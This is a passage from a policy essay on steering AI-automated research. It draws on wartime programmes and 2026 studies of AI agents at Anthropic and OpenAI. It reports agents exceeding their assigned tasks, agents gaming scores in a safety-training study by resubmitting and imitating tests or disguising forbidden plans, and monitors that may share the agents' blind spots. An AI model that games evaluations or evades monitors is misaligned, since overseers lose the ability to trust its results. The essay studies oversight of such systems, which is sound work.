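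The goal may be harder to change than the procedures. The White House's AI website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race that the country intends to win, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Officials who start from that position would find it much harder to recommend slowing down than to recommend better security and faster reporting, and American officials have misjudged a race before.

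Congress could ask different questions. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacks congressional authorization. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November's elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On January 3, 40 days before the report is due, they gain the power to subpoena witnesses (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The new chairmen may not use that power. Truman's committee had similar powers in 1943 and dropped its inquiry after a phone call.

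Knowing more would not by itself let Congress stop anything. It ended Total Information Awareness by refusing to pay for it, but private money pays for most advanced AI. Congress would need a new law, and Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes with everyone present:

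290 − 259 = 31 Republicans in the House

67 − 56 = 11 Republicans in the Senate

That is a lot to ask, but it is conceivable. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that some Republicans have backed proposals to slow AI development, and that 64 percent of Americans in a September poll thought it was too fast.

Some lawmakers in Congress want AI companies to keep a "kill switch" that could shut down a system after a breach. This would be useful in an emergency, but the company could start training a successor the next day. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. An advocacy group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all development of the most advanced systems, and has modeled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Either measure would need a definition of the systems it covers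 that inspectors could apply, and a halt in one country would not solve Baruch's problem.

Senator Chris Van Hollen has backed a joint committee on AI, similar to the one Congress created for atomic energy. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a separate House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A joint committee could develop expertise that most members of Congress lack. The atomic energy committee developed such expertise and then used it to press for a bigger bomb, so who sits on an AI committee and what its mandate says would matter at least as much as whether it exists.

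## Do the lessons hold when the researchers are AI systems?

A congressional committee would have trouble finding out how much AI research AI systems already do, because most of the figures come from the companies that build those systems. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". The figures also mostly cover AI research, so they are a poor guide to how far AI has automated research in chemistry or medicine.

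### How much of the research AI systems do

Anthropic rates its own research on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 percent was at AL3 or higher, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders cannot check.

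In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every human workday. That figure measures running time rather than useful output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed human intervention. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

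The newest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The table draws on three accounts of the assessment: The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* and Lorica's commentary *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

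| Measure | Compared with before | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index | 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
| Progress under different analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| Progress when other companies' models are included | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| METR's overall range | 1.3 to 3 times | Diario Popular |
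| Employees' estimates of their own productivity, compared with working without AI | About 12 times | The Indian Express |

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The employees' much higher figure comes from informal polls, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Even if the employees are right, faster individual work does not speed up a project that is waiting for something else.

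Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Her claim is plausible but not certain, because some estimates put the speedup as low as a factor of 1.1.

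### Two rejected papers

A system can improve benchmark scores without being able to handle an open question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was prepared for. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialized chips for each question. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

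The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with ideas much like the researchers' own, then dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer in the setup never accepted a draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

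Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, which might do better.

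The agents' main failure was one a good DARPA program manager is supposed to prevent. On the second day, somebody needed to tell them that their approach was not working and that they had the time and money to try another.

### Computing power moves faster than scientists

The OSRD took about 16 months to involve 78 percent of leading American physicists in its projects, but a company can move computing power between projects in days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Use for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

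These figures are enough to estimate the change in the total. Suppose the Astra work had been using 100 units. The other models gained:

0.85 × 59.2 ≈ 50.3 units

That was a 17.2 percent increase, so they had been using:

50.3 ÷ 0.172 ≈ 293 units

The total therefore fell by about 9 units out of 393, or 2 percent.

This strengthens the OSRD's case for central priorities, because a director who chooses the wrong problem can correct the mistake quickly. But it also suggests that prohibitions are a weak way to steer research, since OpenAI's restrictions freed computing power and researchers found other uses for it. A government that wanted protective research to come first would have to say which projects should get the chips, in addition to restricting others.

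Human attention is harder to move. Anthropic's agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for people, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in the fall of 2025 to 22 percent the following spring. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news article on the same Anthropic study.

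So skilled people are still scarcer than money, as the OSRD found, although the scarce skill is increasingly judgment. A director can move chips from advertising to vaccine design overnight, but advertising experts cannot check the vaccine designs.

### Companies own most of the capacity

The OSRD did not own most of its contractors' laboratories either, but the war helped it persuade them to put its projects first. AI companies have less reason to do that for a government. During a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. For the part of that research that AI drove, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic cautions in *AI is now building AI* (Raj) that these shares are not complete measures of effort, because safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. Still, Anthropic chose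 the split, and no public body had a say in it.

An owner can also influence what its customers study. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its Fable 5 model's ability to do advanced AI research. This could be a sensible precaution, and it is close to differential technological development. But it gives a company control that no OSRD contractor had, since MIT could not reduce the abilities of physicists at other universities.

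Private ownership weakens the lesson that a central body can set the country's research priorities, unless the government first buys or commandeers a large amount of computing power. Private ownership also strengthens the case for buying results, because the government can do that without owning the laboratory.

It also makes the Manhattan Project's problem with outside oversight more relevant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. That is a reasonable argument for not publishing the details, but not for withholding them from an official who has to decide whether the research is safe. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators access comparable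 to its employees'. These evaluators will know much more than Truman did in 1943, but they may not have any power over the company's money or plans.

### Laboratories, factories and trials still take time

An AI system may suggest a drug in minutes, but finding out how the drug affects patients over ten years still takes ten years. The lesson from Warp Speed, to pay early for trials and factories, therefore still applies. It may become more important, because these slow steps take up a larger share of the total time when the research before them gets faster.

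Software has slow steps too. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Some experiments on AI also take a long time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that could test a new training method in about 30 minutes. But some kinds of misbehavior may appear only after a model has been working for days, and researchers would need many such runs to study them. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

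The same problem could affect the balance between attack and defense. Developing a vaccine requires a factory and a clinical trial, but writing software to break into hospitals requires neither. If automated research makes the thinking easier for everyone, it will probably help the attacker sooner. A funder who wanted protection to arrive first would have to spend heavily on laboratories and factories.

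### AI systems need no recruiting and may not object

The OSRD had to persuade institutions to lend it their best people, but a company with enough chips can start more copies of a model. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. The OSRD's methods of attracting researchers therefore matter less. Its patent terms are still useful, because the companies that own the models will want to know who owns the inventions.

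Secret programs could also become easier to run. A program with a few dozen people and thousands of AI agents would have far fewer potential spies than the Manhattan Project, but also fewer people who could warn the public.

The atomic scientists' objections changed very little during the war, but afterward some of them helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control. They could do so because they had worked on the project. AI companies still have employees with that kind of inside knowledge. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". If AI systems do most of the research, fewer employees will know enough to make a warning like his credible.

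An AI system that does not object may still disobey, and in several incidents in 2026 agents went beyond their assigned tasks. To catch this, Anthropic runs every agent action on its main internal platform through an automatic monitor, which blocked about one in 47,000 in August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These checks may catch an agent that breaks the rules, but they do not replace a scientist who thinks the company has chosen the wrong goal.

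This difference makes it more important that someone outside a program can stop it, since it would be unwise to count on the researchers to do so.

### Checking that the work served the objective

OSRD contracts stated a broad objective and left the method to the contractor. The physicists at MIT knew what a radar set was for, and most of them wanted to win the war, so they were unlikely to build one that passed its test but was useless in a plane. An AI system may follow the wording of an objective but miss its purpose, so anyone who gives it the same freedom has to check the result more carefully.

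Chen and colleagues studied *alignment failures*, ways a model behaves badly, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They chose ten that researchers already know how to measure. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train the behavior out of a small model.

The agents chose their own methods. They read a survey of earlier research, wrote a short paper describing each method before they saw its results, and shared their findings with one another. An automatic monitor checked the code, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

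(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 60 to 80 percent would get (80 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. If a method scored 0.9 on one test and 0.1 on another, the ordinary average would be 0.5, but the geometric mean is:

√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3

An agent therefore could not do well by fixing only the easiest test. The evaluation also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

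The best method for each failure also improved the model's behavior on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up when another AI system questioned the trained models in longer conversations.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

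The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150. Running all five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost:

5 × 48 × $4 = $960

Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, so a full run by the agents, with about 150 attempts, cost less than one person's working day. (The $960 leaves out the chips that trained the models.)

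Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This result supports the OSRD's practice of leaving the method to the researcher, but it is not evidence against steering, because people chose the goal and the tests for both groups.

Their results are less encouraging about pursuing parallel routes. For the problem of models agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic training technique. Using five copies of one model is a bit like developing five vaccines on one platform. The agents did benefit from sharing results, though. In a single run where they could not read one another's results, the score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. One run proves little, but the drop is what Feynman's experience at Los Alamos would lead us to expect.

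The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a winning method. But the monitors ran on the same model as the agents, so they might share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents were not trying very hard to hide.

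The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded here and failed in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. The most obvious difference is that these agents had a score to improve, while the others had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. This difference matters for safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to judge, both people and AI systems can miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong result.

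Two older lessons about checking matter more when the researcher is an AI system, which may aim to pass a test without serving the test's purpose. DARPA's managers agree on the tests before a program starts, and the companies selling vaccines to Warp Speed could not judge their own products.

### A trial of directed research

An organizer can start several identical teams of AI systems from the same point and set priorities for only some of them, which allows a rough test of what difference the priorities make. Nobody could test the OSRD this way, by running it once with Bush's priorities and once without them.

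A useful trial could begin with 20 protective goals in computer security, such as removing a certain kind of flaw from a widely used program without breaking it. For each goal, independent experts would write a test and keep it secret. The organizers would set up eight teams of agents for each goal, all with the same model, background reading, computing power and hours of human supervision. They would tell the goal to four teams picked at random. They would tell the other four only to do valuable research in computer security, and those teams' human supervisors would choose the problems. No team could see another team's work.

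Every week the organizers would run each team's results through the secret test and record when a team first passed. Suppose all four directed teams passed before any of the others. If direction made no difference, the chance of that would be one in the number of ways to choose four teams out of eight:

1 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.4%

That would be good evidence for one goal, and the results for the other 19 would show whether it was typical. At Chen and colleagues' prices, a team of five agents running continuously for 30 days would cost $14,400 in model use. All 160 teams would cost about $2.3 million, plus the chips and the supervisors' pay.

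The directed teams would probably win, since only they would know what to aim for, so the size of their lead would be the more useful result. A government would gain little by choosing the goals if the undirected teams usually reached them a week later, but a lot if most of those teams never did. The organizers should also test every team's work against all 20 goals, and ask experts who do not know which teams had instructions to judge the rest of it. Otherwise they would miss whatever the directed teams gave up to reach their goal.

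A trial in computer security would not show what happens in medicine. The organizers could repeat it with goals that require laboratory work and record how long each team spent waiting for experiments. If both groups spent most of the month waiting, additional funding should go to the laboratory.
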